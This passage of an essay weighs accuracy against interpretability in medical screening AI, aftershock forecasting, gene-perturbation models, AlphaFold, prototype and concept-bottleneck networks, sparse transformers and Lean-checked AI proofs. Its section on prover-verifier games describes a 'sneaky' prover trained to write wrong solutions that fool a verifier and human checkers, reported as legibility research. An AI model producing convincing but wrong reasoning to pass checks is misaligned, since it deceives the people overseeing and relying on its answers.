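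Barnett and colleagues (2021) made a different part of the reasoning visible with a network that compares parts of a suspicious mass with stored examples, called prototypes, and bases its answer on the resemblance. Grote uses the network as his main example of moderate interpretability because it imitates how radiologists reason from earlier cases. Barnett and colleagues found that it classified the margin of a mass, which may be smooth or spiky, as accurately as a black box trained on the same images. But a margin label is a radiologist's description, so equal accuracy on margins doesn't show that the two networks recognise cancer equally well.

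### Whether a biopsy is a gold standard

Doctors usually treat a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample under a microscope, as the gold standard for diagnosing cancer. In *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, Adamson and Welch (2019) argue that early cancer has no such standard, because pathologists can disagree about whether the same sample is cancer. They also point to overdiagnosis, in which pathologists correctly identify a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. A model trained on pathologists' answers could find more of these harmless cancers, faster, and expose more people to treatment they don't need.

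If pathologists' disagreements produce random errors in the labels, those errors shrink the gap in AUC between two models without reversing it. Adamson and Welch suggest a partial remedy: have several pathologists label each sample, and give models a third category for samples on which the pathologists disagree.

Overdiagnosis is harder to deal with because even a unanimous panel can't see the future. Take 100 cancers confirmed by biopsy, 20 of which would never do harm:

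| | Harmful cancers found (of 80) | Harmless cancers found (of 20) | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| Interpretable model | 64 | 8 | 72 |

The black box is ahead by six cancers when scored against the biopsies, but the interpretable model is better for the patients on both counts. Different numbers could just as well favour the black box. Nobody can fill in such a table for real patients, because doctors treat most of the cancers they find and, as with asthma, this hides what would have happened without treatment.

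Biopsy can show fairly reliably which of two models finds more of what pathologists call cancer. Pathologists agree much more often about invasive tumours than about borderline changes, and a tissue sample is better evidence than a radiologist's opinion of an image. The objection to biopsy applies to the further claim that the model which finds more is better for patients.

### Five tools in one hospital

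Many medical AI tools have weaker labels than a biopsy. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, give a full account of the 11-month study behind the MIT Sloan article. They watched 23 managers in the radiology department of a large American hospital decide whether to adopt the five tools, all of which fell short in the hospital's own pilots:

| Tool | Published score | Developers' labels | Main labels in the pilot | Result |
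|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists | Went forward |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Two radiologists in agreement | Went forward |
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 | Outlines drawn by experts | One neuroradiologist | Went forward |
| Breast mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy | One radiologist | Stalled |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy or one-year follow-up | One radiologist | Stalled |

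The managers first looked for faults in the tools and then began to doubt the labels. For bone age, radiologists used different atlases and had no outside way to check who was right. The radiologists who supplied the expert readings for the mammogram tool had not seen the patients' earlier images, so that they and the software would have the same information. In practice, a radiologist who ignored earlier images would be committing malpractice. The tool's published lead over these radiologists is therefore weak evidence that it would outperform radiologists in their normal work.

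Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that the scores reflected experts' answers but not the practices that make those answers reliable, such as comparing earlier images, ordering another kind of scan or asking a colleague. Their argument is persuasive, but uncertain labels probably don't explain every disappointment. For example, reasonable disagreement among experts would not excuse the error that one manager complained about after seeing the brain tool's outlines: "It takes half the scalp with it."

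The two breast tools raise the opposite problem. Their developers had used biopsies as ground truth, but the hospital relied mostly on one radiologist's opinion because biopsies and long follow-up were costly or unavailable. When a tool and a radiologist disagreed, the pilot often couldn't show which was wrong, so some of the tools' apparent mistakes may have been correct.

The hospital's managers did accept the triage tool despite the uncertain labels, because it only moved urgent X-rays up the queue and a radiologist would still read every one. None of the five tools was an interpretable model, but an interpretable model would have been just as hard to judge against these labels.

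### A test by outcome in Sweden

Testing a tool on patients and tracking their outcomes can reduce reliance on expert opinion. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) report that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. False alarms did not increase. Cancers diagnosed between screenings (interval cancers) were 12% less common with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant.

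Interval cancers are a particularly useful label. They appear after the screening, whatever the software or the radiologist thought of the image, and many come to light because a woman has symptoms, which makes them less likely to be harmless. The detection rate is easier to inflate, because every harmless cancer found at screening raises it. The published percentages show how much this could matter. For every 100 interval cancers in the group without AI, and assuming groups of equal size, they imply these numbers:

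| | Found at screening | Interval cancers | Share found at screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 282 | 100 | 73.8% |
| Radiologists with AI | 363 | 88 | 80.5% |

Screening with AI found 81 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 12. Some of the other 69 were probably dangerous cancers that the next screening would otherwise have caught, and some may have been harmless. Longer follow-up could help separate the two. If AI only leads to earlier diagnoses, later screenings should find correspondingly fewer cancers in the group screened with AI.

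The trial is much better evidence that AI can help a screening programme than an AUC on stored images. Interim results had also shown that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial is the kind of test London asks for, but it doesn't show that the tool had to be opaque, because no group was screened with an interpretable model.

Researchers could add such a group, but they would need a very large trial. The difference between two AI systems would probably be smaller than the difference between using AI and not using it, and 106,000 women were too few to confirm a 12% reduction in interval cancers. Detecting a difference half that size would take roughly four times as many women.

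## Natural science: earthquakes, genes and proteins

Forecasting an aftershock doesn't change where it happens, whereas treating a patient changes the outcome that a medical model is later scored on. Seismometers record aftershocks, sequencing machines count the RNA in cells, and laboratories can determine a protein's shape with X-rays or electron microscopes. Most of these labels are direct measurements, near the top of the earlier ranking of ground truths. If doubtful labels were the main obstacle to settling whether accuracy must be traded for interpretability, the question should be easier to settle in these fields.

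### Thirteen thousand parameters against two

Seismologists can forecast fairly well how many aftershocks will follow a large earthquake and how quickly they will die away, but where they will strike is harder to predict. A common guide to location is the Coulomb stress change, an estimate of how far the earthquake has pushed nearby faults towards slipping. DeVries, Viégas and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the locations more accurately in *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (2018). They divided the area around each earthquake into cells and labeled a cell "yes" if it contained at least one aftershock. On earthquakes held back for testing, the network had an AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.583 for Coulomb stress.

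For each cell, the network received the sizes of the six components of the stress change and the negatives of those sizes, making 12 numbers in all. It had six layers of 50 units. The first layer had 12 × 50 weights and 50 constants, or 650 parameters. Each of the next five had 50 × 50 weights and 50 constants, or 2,550 parameters, and the output had 51, for a total of 13,451.

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, got an AUC of 0.85 on the same data from a logistic regression with two parameters:

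P = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ x))

Here x is a single measure of stress, such as the sum of the sizes of the components. They then dropped stress, which nobody measures directly, and used the distance r from the cell to the nearest part of the rupture and the average slip d of the fault, both in metres:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d

This model has three parameters and an AUC of 0.86. Anyone can work through it with a calculator:

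| Distance from rupture | Average slip | z | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 1 m | 3.22 | 96% |
| 10 km | 1 m | 0.90 | 71% |
| 100 km | 1 m | −1.42 | 19% |
| 10 km | 10 m | 2.06 | 89% |

The weight on distance is twice the size of the weight on slip, so a cell twice as far away has the same risk if the fault slipped four times as much. A rule like that would be hard to work out from a model with 13,451 parameters.

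The predicted probabilities are far too high for a real map, because the training sample was balanced between cells with and without aftershocks. Of the cells that the stress regression rated above 50%, only 5.4% contained an aftershock, and the figure for the network was the same. The AUC doesn't reveal this because it depends only on how the cells are ranked.

Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019) quotes Brendan Meade, one of the network's creators, replying that the close match with a simpler model was "a core result of our paper". His reply is fair, because DeVries and colleagues had reported that each of three simple stress measures explained more than 98% of the variance in the network's predictions. They had followed Breiman's advice to get the accuracy first and then find out where it comes from. But Mignan and Broccardo note that largely the same team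 had already scored those stress measures at about 0.85 in 2017, a year before the network. The network had a large lead over Coulomb stress, but not over the best simple model its creators knew. The two sides hardly disagree about accuracy, since both accept that a very short formula comes close to the network.

Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, argues that the extra parameters gained nothing because of how the problem was set up. Treating each cell as a separate case discarded the cells' arrangement on the map and left an ordinary table with 12 columns and a label. A shortage of rows is an unlikely explanation, because the data scientist Rajiv Shah, in the code repository *aftershocks issues*, got similar results from 1,500 rows instead of the original 4.7 million. Those millions of rows came from only 199 earthquakes, so they contain much less information than 4.7 million independent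 rows would. Shah also suspected leakage between the training and test data, which DeVries and Meade denied. Any leakage would probably have helped the network more than a two-parameter formula, yet the network still did no better.

### Giving the network the whole map

The tie therefore applies to a network that looks at one cell at a time. Zhu (2026), in *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models*, gave a network called QuakeGen maps of recent earthquakes and had it generate a complete map of the coming ones. Zhu compared it with two established statistical models. The US Geological Survey's Reasenberg–Jones model assumes that aftershocks follow a fixed pattern of decay. ETAS (epidemic-type aftershock sequence) lets every earthquake trigger others:

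rate of earthquakes = background rate + the sum of contributions from all past earthquakes

Each past earthquake's contribution grows with its magnitude and shrinks with time and distance. The version Zhu used has nine main parameters, each with a stated role, so it is reasonable to call it interpretable.

One of Zhu's scores measures how much probability a forecast places where earthquakes actually occurred, relative to a forecast that spreads it evenly. The score is logarithmic, and an advantage of 0.7 means about twice as much probability in the right places. These are the median scores:

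| Forecast | Statistical model | QuakeGen |
|---|---|---|
| 80 large sequences worldwide, first month | 0.99 (Reasenberg–Jones) | 1.64 |
| Southern California, next day | 1.49 (ETAS) | 1.66 |
| Southern California, next week | 1.33 (ETAS) | 1.64 |

The first row shows a real gap of nearly a factor of two. The gap is larger over the first three hours, but that window includes the 1.6 hours of aftershocks that QuakeGen had already been given. Aftershocks tend to line up along the broken fault, as QuakeGen's forecasts do, while the Reasenberg–Jones forecast is more nearly circular. In California, where dense records let ETAS trace the faults too, Zhu describes the improvement as modest.

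The choice of simple model may again explain part of the worldwide gap. The halo forms because the Reasenberg–Jones forecast measures distance from the points where earthquakes started. Mignan and Broccardo's formula measures distance from the whole rupture, so its forecast would be stretched along the fault, but Zhu didn't test that formula. It would also be hard to use in the first hours after an earthquake, when a map of the rupture is rarely available.

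Other neural networks have done less well. Zhu reports that networks that model earthquakes one at a time have yet to beat a well-tuned ETAS on a shared benchmark. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (Igilik, 2026) rechecks Igilik's earlier claim that a network predicted weekly earthquake counts in Central Asia better than a linear model. The network had a separate adjustment for each area, and the linear model didn't. With that difference removed, the network's advantage was 3.4% and not statistically significant. The advantage came from one week in one area, out of 4,420 area-week combinations, and without that case the network was 0.7% worse than the linear model.

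Igilik's study also shows that instrument records can be misleading. The regional catalogue is incomplete below magnitude 4.5. For earthquakes above that threshold, ETAS underestimated the number of unusually busy weeks by a factor of 8.3. Including the smaller, incompletely recorded earthquakes reduced the apparent factor to 2.8.

### Adding up the effects of genes

In a gene perturbation experiment, researchers raise or lower the activity of one or two genes in a cell and measure the effect on the others. Humans have roughly 20,000 genes, which make about 200 million pairs, so no laboratory can test every pair. Several teams have trained large neural networks on RNA measurements from millions of cells, hoping to predict the results of experiments that nobody has done.

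Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five of these pretrained models and two other deep networks. Their first dataset came from a line of cancer cells in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models could train on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and had to predict the other half. Two very simple models, which used none of the data on pairs, served as baselines:

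- No change: prediction = y₀
- Additive: prediction = y_A + y_B − y₀

Here y₀ is a gene's activity in untreated cells, and y_A and y_B are its activity after perturbing A or B alone, all on a logarithmic scale. If a gene's activity is 5.0 in untreated cells, 6.0 after perturbing A and 5.5 after perturbing B, the additive model predicts 6.5 after perturbing both.

The score was the distance between the predicted and the observed activity of the 1,000 most active genes:

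error = √( sum over genes of (predicted − observed)² )

All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the additive model.

None of the networks found interactions between genes better than the no-change model did. Defenders of the networks might consider these interactions, where the effects of two genes don't simply add up, the interesting biology. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 of them among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. The additive model can't predict any of them, by definition. The no-change model can find some, because predicting no change where the separate effects add up to a large one implies that the two genes dampen each other's effects.

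A second task was to predict the effect of perturbing a gene that no training experiment had touched. One baseline predicted the average result of all the training experiments every time. The other was a linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Each row of G describes a measured gene with ten numbers, and each row of P does the same for a perturbed gene. W is a ten-by-ten grid of weights, and b holds each measured gene's average. None of the networks consistently beat either baseline.

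The comparison was careful. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the networks' developers to check the code, and ran some networks in a way that might have given them an advantage by leaking test data. But the comparison covered only four datasets, all from cancer cells. It also tests simplicity more than interpretability. The additive model is easy to follow, but each of the ten numbers in the linear model combines thousands of genes, and a biologist could not easily say what it means.

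### The dispute about the score

Critics accepted the measurements and objected to the way the models were scored. Suppose that a perturbation raises 10 of 1,000 genes by 2 units and leaves the rest alone. One model predicts no change. Another predicts the ten changes perfectly but is off by 0.25 on every other gene:

| Model | Squared error, 10 changed genes | Squared error, other 990 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
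| No change | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Finds the changes | 0 | 61.9 | 61.9 |

*Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that squared error gives the best score to a model that has learned nothing. It makes a different objection to the Pearson delta, another common score, which is the correlation between predicted and observed changes from untreated cells. Perturbed cells may all differ from untreated ones in some shared way, for example because the procedure stresses them. A model that predicts this shared shift every time will then get a good correlation without knowing anything about the perturbed gene. *Systema* proposes measuring changes from the average perturbed cell instead. It also found that simple averages did about as well as established networks across ten datasets.

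Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, tested the scores used to judge these models. A useful score should rate a near-perfect prediction, such as one based on a repeat of the same experiment, far above an uninformative one, such as the average. Across 14 datasets, squared error and the usual Pearson delta often failed to separate the two, while scores that gave more weight to the changed genes, or used rankings, separated them consistently. On those scores, deep networks beat the average, the no-change model and the linear model, and sometimes the additive model.

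This is a serious reply, but it doesn't refute the original result. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also scored the models on pairs using only the most changed genes, and the networks still predicted less accurately than addition. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) point out in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* that a score that counts only the changed genes is also flawed, because it includes no negative examples. It would give the second model in the table above full marks despite 990 false predictions of change. A score that separates perfect predictions from useless ones may still rank two mediocre models in the wrong order for a particular purpose.

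Work from 2026 has not produced a clear winner. In *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026), a linear model had the highest Pearson delta, 0.515, against 0.460 for the best deep network, though it represented genes using numbers taken from a language model. *P2P* (2026) introduces a method that beat five others, including a linear one, on four datasets. On one of them, its correlation was 0.70, against 0.64 for the next best. In *The Delta Gap* (November 2026), a trivial linear model again beat every deep variant tested.

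*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, applying 24 metrics to 13 methods on 25 datasets. The correlation between predicted and observed gene activity was above 0.95 for most models on most datasets, largely because the activity of most genes barely changes. A deep model called PerturbNet correctly identified, on average, 56% of the genes that changed most when a new gene was perturbed, and most other methods failed on several datasets. For pairs of perturbed genes with at least one in the training data, additive and linear models often did better than more complex ones.

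So the additive model remains hard to beat for pairs of genes whose separate effects are known, while for new genes the ranking of the models depends on which score is used. A biologist has good reason to prefer PerturbNet for a shortlist of affected genes, but may do as well with an average for the whole activity profile. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze write that the difficulty of benchmarking is "not even a matter of 'ground truth'". The condition set by the third view of the trade-off is therefore too weak here. People can accept the same RNA counts and still disagree about which model is more accurate, because a prediction with 1,000 parts can be close to the truth in some ways and far from it in others.

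### AlphaFold and the missing rival

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. In 2020 it entered CASP, a regular contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so the answers can't be in the training data.

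Jumper and colleagues, who built AlphaFold, reported in 2021 that its median error in predicting a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms across. Errors in the laboratory structures used as references are unlikely to explain that lead, because an error in a reference can change each method's measured error by at most about the same distance. For a protein on which the two methods had these median errors, the reference would have to be wrong by at least 0.92 ångströms, half the lead, in AlphaFold's favour to change the ranking.

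No interpretable model predicts protein structures nearly as accurately as AlphaFold, and the next best method wasn't interpretable either. Grote and Buchholz argue that accuracy should take priority in this case. Nobody understands the mechanism of folding well enough to build an interpretable alternative, and researchers can treat each prediction as a hypothesis to check in the laboratory. These are good reasons to use AlphaFold, but they don't show whether it has to be opaque.

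Whether interpretability requires a loss of accuracy in predicting protein structure depends on what counts as interpretable. Rule lists, small trees and additive models would almost certainly be less accurate. Amino acids far apart on the chain can end up touching, so the effect of one depends on many others. A short list of rules or a sum of separate curves can't represent that, so the approximation error of these models must be large. Noise is a reason to expect simple models to catch up with complex ones in predicting rearrest or loan default, but not here, because the sequence of many proteins nearly determines their shape.

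Nobody knows whether models that are interpretable in a wider sense must give up accuracy. The forces between atoms that fold a protein follow physical laws that fit on a few pages, so a compact description exists in principle. But using those laws to predict a fold can take a calculation too large for anyone to follow step by step. Such a calculation would fail Lipton's strictest test of transparency, even though every part of it means something.

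Grote and Buchholz suggest that researchers may later work out which parts of a complex model matter and build a simpler one that is nearly as accurate. They acknowledge that nobody has tried this on AlphaFold. The aftershock network shows that such a reduction is possible, but the simple stress measures were already known. Until someone makes a serious attempt, the lack of an interpretable model that rivals AlphaFold is strong evidence that teams with today's tools must choose between accuracy and interpretability, but weaker evidence that they will always have to.

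### Data, signal and score

The three cases differ in several ways at once:

| | Aftershock locations | Gene perturbations | Protein structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Millions of cells on maps, from 199 earthquakes | Dozens to about 2,000 perturbations per dataset | Structures of about 100,000 different proteins |
| Signal | Strong effect of distance, but much chance in each cell | Often weak and close to the noise | Strong for many proteins |
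| Score | Both sides accepted the AUC | Disputed | Set by the contest's organisers |
| Simple models | Tie with the 2018 network | Ahead or behind, depending on task and score | Far behind |

The complex model leads most clearly where there are many independent examples and the signal is strong, as the theory of estimation error would predict. The choice of score also matters less when the lead is large, since most reasonable measures of distance would rank AlphaFold first. In genetics, the differences are small enough for the choice of score to determine which model ranks first.

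Three cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, because proteins have the advantage over genes on all of them. A result from genetics suggests that the kind of data matters as well as the amount. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that pretraining on millions of ordinary cells helped little with predicting the effects of new genes, while pretraining on perturbation experiments in another type of cell helped consistently. A linear model that used those experiments beat all the others.

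## Images, language and proof

The columns in a credit file already have meanings, such as the number of late payments, but the individual pixel values in a photograph do not. A common input size for image networks is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers, and no single one helps tell a sparrow from a finch. If the photographer moves slightly to the left, nearly all the numbers change although the bird is the same. An additive model with one curve per pixel would fail here, so a model has to build its own features from the pixels. Text raises the same problem because what a word contributes depends on the words around it.

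For raw data like these, Rudin and colleagues accept a neural network with only some readable parts, and they say that such networks lose no accuracy even on the hardest image benchmarks. This is a weaker kind of interpretability than the one they prefer for tabular data. Even if the weaker kind doesn't reduce accuracy on raw data, the stronger kind might.

### Birds and prototypes

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which identifies birds roughly as a birdwatcher might, by comparing parts of the bird with known examples. Rudin was one of its creators. They trained it on photographs of 200 species, and it classifies a new photograph like this:

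1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 patches and describes each patch with a list of at least 128 numbers.
2. The model stores ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all. Each one is the description of a patch from a training photograph, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow.
3. For each prototype, the model finds the closest patch in the new photograph. If d is the distance between the two descriptions, their similarity is log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
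4. The model adds up the similarities for each species, with a weight for each prototype, and converts the totals into probabilities.

In one example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow had a similarity of 3.954 to the head of that species and 1.447 to the head of a Brewer's sparrow. The similarity formula implies that the squared distance to the Brewer's sparrow head is about 16 times as large. Training starts with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between it and every other species. With only these two prototypes and those weights, the clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 and the Brewer's sparrow scores −0.53, which gives the clay-colored sparrow a probability of 98%.

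The prototypes start as arbitrary lists of numbers that training adjusts, and these can't be viewed as images. The method therefore replaces each one with the nearest real patch from a photograph of the same species, then refits the final weights. The replacement can reduce accuracy because it moves the prototypes away from where training put them. Chen and colleagues prove that if the prototypes don't move far, the score of the correct species can fall only by a limited amount.

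ProtoPNet's developers report accuracy "comparable" with the same network without prototypes. To match some of the best image networks of the time, they combined several ProtoPNets. Three combined would have 6,000 prototypes, so the last few points of accuracy made the model harder to read, much as pair terms do in an additive model.

It is also unclear how much a prototype explains. A person can see that the model matched one wing to another, but not whether it did so because of the colour, the texture or the outline. The model computes the distance from the image network's own features, which are as unreadable here as in the mammography models. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ...*, built a separate method to explain ProtoPNet's prototypes, although ProtoPNet was designed to need no post-hoc explanation. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks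 Like Those*, show several patches for each prototype instead of one, and they too report comparable accuracy. If all the patches are the same shade of blue, the reader can guess that the match depends on colour. Researchers have since extended prototypes beyond pictures. *This looks like what?* (2025), a paper on the open problems of these models, cites versions for judging sentiment and for other sequences.

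### Concepts that carry more than their names

A concept bottleneck model uses named concepts in place of example patches. One network predicts from the photograph whether the bird has a hooked beak, black wings and so on. A second model, often a simple linear one, predicts the species from those answers alone:

concepts = g(photograph)

species = f(concepts)

The training photographs need labels for concepts, such as whether the beak is hooked, as well as for species. But if the model wrongly identifies a beak as hooked, a birdwatcher can correct that label and get a new prediction.

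The bottleneck can reduce accuracy. Suppose ten of 200 equally common species form five pairs, and the two species in each pair have the same answer for every concept. The second model can't tell them apart, so it will get half of those birds wrong, which lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points however well the rest of the model works. More concepts would reduce the loss, but people would have to think of them and label them.

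A model can avoid the loss without gaining any new concepts, because the first network usually passes on probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. If both species in a pair have black wings, the network might give "black wings" a probability of 0.99 for one and 0.90 for the other. Both answers count as correct, so the concept looks perfectly accurate, but the second model can use the difference to identify the species and recover the 2.5 points. Researchers call this concept leakage, which is different from leakage between training and test data. It makes the explanation shown to the birdwatcher misleading, because black wings don't distinguish the two species.

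One way to look for leakage is to round every concept to yes or no, refit the second model and measure its accuracy again. Rounding also discards real uncertainty about a blurred photograph, so the drop in accuracy is a rough upper limit on what leakage contributed. Rudin and colleagues include a concept bottleneck model from 2020 in their list of networks that don't sacrifice accuracy. Such a result is much better evidence about whether interpretability reduces accuracy if it holds after rounding. The concept labels are a second ground truth that can also be wrong, because an annotator who can't see a bird's beak clearly has to guess.

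### A language model made mostly of zeros

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which each layer can copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Their weights are hard to interpret partly because each neuron connects to many others and is involved in many unrelated tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a study from OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by removing most of the connections.

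The researchers trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights in use and gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do it. They switched off units by freezing them at their average values, removing as many as they could while keeping the circuit's loss on the task at 0.15, which means a probability of about 86% for the right answer. A circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights left in it, and the overall score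 is the geometric mean of the circuit sizes across the 20 tasks.

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit that matches a closing quotation mark to the opening one has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

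Small circuits aren't necessarily understandable, so the best evidence that researchers understand one comes from a prediction that could have failed. The model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. But they studied only three circuits this closely, picked them because they looked simple, and needed about a day of a researcher's time for each.

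The cost in capability depends on which of two numbers changes:

| Change | Prediction of code | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | Worse | Smaller |
| More weights in total, same number nonzero | Better | Smaller |

The first row shows a clear trade-off. The sparse networks are a subset of the dense ones, and with so much code to learn from, a smaller estimation error is unlikely to make up for the restriction. The second row shows how scale moves the frontier between capability and interpretability. A larger network has more places to put the same number of connections and fewer connections at each neuron, so it can be both more capable and easier to read.

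Gao and colleagues estimate that the larger network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, for both training and use, as a dense model of the same ability. A model that would ordinarily cost $1 million to train would cost at least $100 million. They expect better software to help, but they doubt that sparse models of this kind will ever match the leading ones, and they had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. This strongly supports the limited-time claim, with computing power in place of time. It doesn't show that a readable language model must predict worse when the budget is unlimited. Barbiero's report of interpretable language models that match opaque ones doesn't necessarily contradict these findings, since a model can be readable in some respects without having every connection in a circuit open to inspection.

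The label in these comparisons is unusually clean, because the next token is whatever the programmer typed. It is still a proxy for what most users want, since the model scores best by repeating any mistake the programmer made.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looked at single weights instead of circuits and found a substantial share of the nonzero ones interpretable, far more than in dense models. The paper also reports that a large fraction of all the weights have an explanation when zeros are counted. That result is less impressive, because in a network where 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, almost all the weights are trivially explained.

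Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse model to match an already trained dense model, along with translators between the layers of the two. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the translators to carry that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other mark. The results are preliminary. This use of a sparse model is closer to post-hoc explanation, but it would leave the dense model's accuracy intact.

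### Solutions that people can check

A user may not need to know how a language model works if its answer comes with reasoning that anyone can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this property legibility and tests how much accuracy a model loses for it on school mathematics problems.

They first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became more accurate, but it also began working through each problem several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

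Their alternative used a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, typically with about a thousandth of the computing power. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, training rewards solutions that are correct and that the verifier rates highly. In the "sneaky" role, it rewards solutions that are wrong and that the verifier rates highly.

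The sneaky solutions give the next verifier harder errors to learn from. Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate and people judged their correctness more reliably, while the errors in the sneaky ones became harder for people to spot. At the end, the helpful solutions were as legible as those from before this training and much more often correct, but still less accurate than those of the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap in accuracy a legibility tax.

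The tax may be partly an artefact of the design, in which the model used the written solution to work out the answer and people used the same solution to check it. Kirchner and colleagues point out that one model could reason in whatever way is most accurate and a second could then turn the result into a clear solution, perhaps with little or no loss of accuracy. They also tested only one fairly easy set of problems. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but illegibly, and when it was ten thousand times smaller, training became unstable.

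The method needs ground truth because training has to reward the right answers. School mathematics provides it, but the automatic grader compared only the final answer with the known one, so it would have accepted a solution that reached the right number through faulty steps. People had to judge the solution itself.

### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematics also has a proof checker that is far harder to fool than a small neural network. People or AI systems can write a proof as code in a programming language called Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks each step and accepts it only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, regardless of how the proof was found. For example, if the code has established A, and also that A implies B, the kernel accepts B.

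In November 2026 this settled a question about linear programming, the task of finding the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a given fleet. The limits enclose a many-sided shape, and when a best plan exists it normally lies at a corner. The simplex method, a standard technique, moves from corner to corner along the edges, so it matters how many edges separate two corners. On a cube, which has six sides in three dimensions, any two corners are at most three edges apart. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that the largest such distance never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions.

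OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on November 24. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, welcomed the result, sixteen years after running an online collaboration that had tried to settle the conjecture. Nobody could inspect the counterexamples directly. The smallest has 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to a figure that Huiberts got from an AI system and reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Huiberts, who works on the simplex method, had not looked at the proof but believed it because it came with a Lean certificate.

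That position is reasonable, and it doesn't depend on anyone understanding the model. Without the Lean certificate, a reader would have less reason to trust the proof. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science, in *'Proof by intimidation'*, that AI-written arguments "will always look convincing", whether right or wrong. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes OpenAI's warning that not all of the proofs in its collection have a Lean version and that some of those without one "could have issues".

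Two things can still go wrong. First, Lean checks the statement in the code, which may differ from the one mathematicians have in mind. This is the gap between label and target again, but here it is usually small enough for people to check, because a statement can be short even when its proof is enormous. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is an example. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced it with the AI model Claude and published it on November 20 as about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that this is far too long for any person to check. According to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, the experts who verified the proof confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly and proves it.

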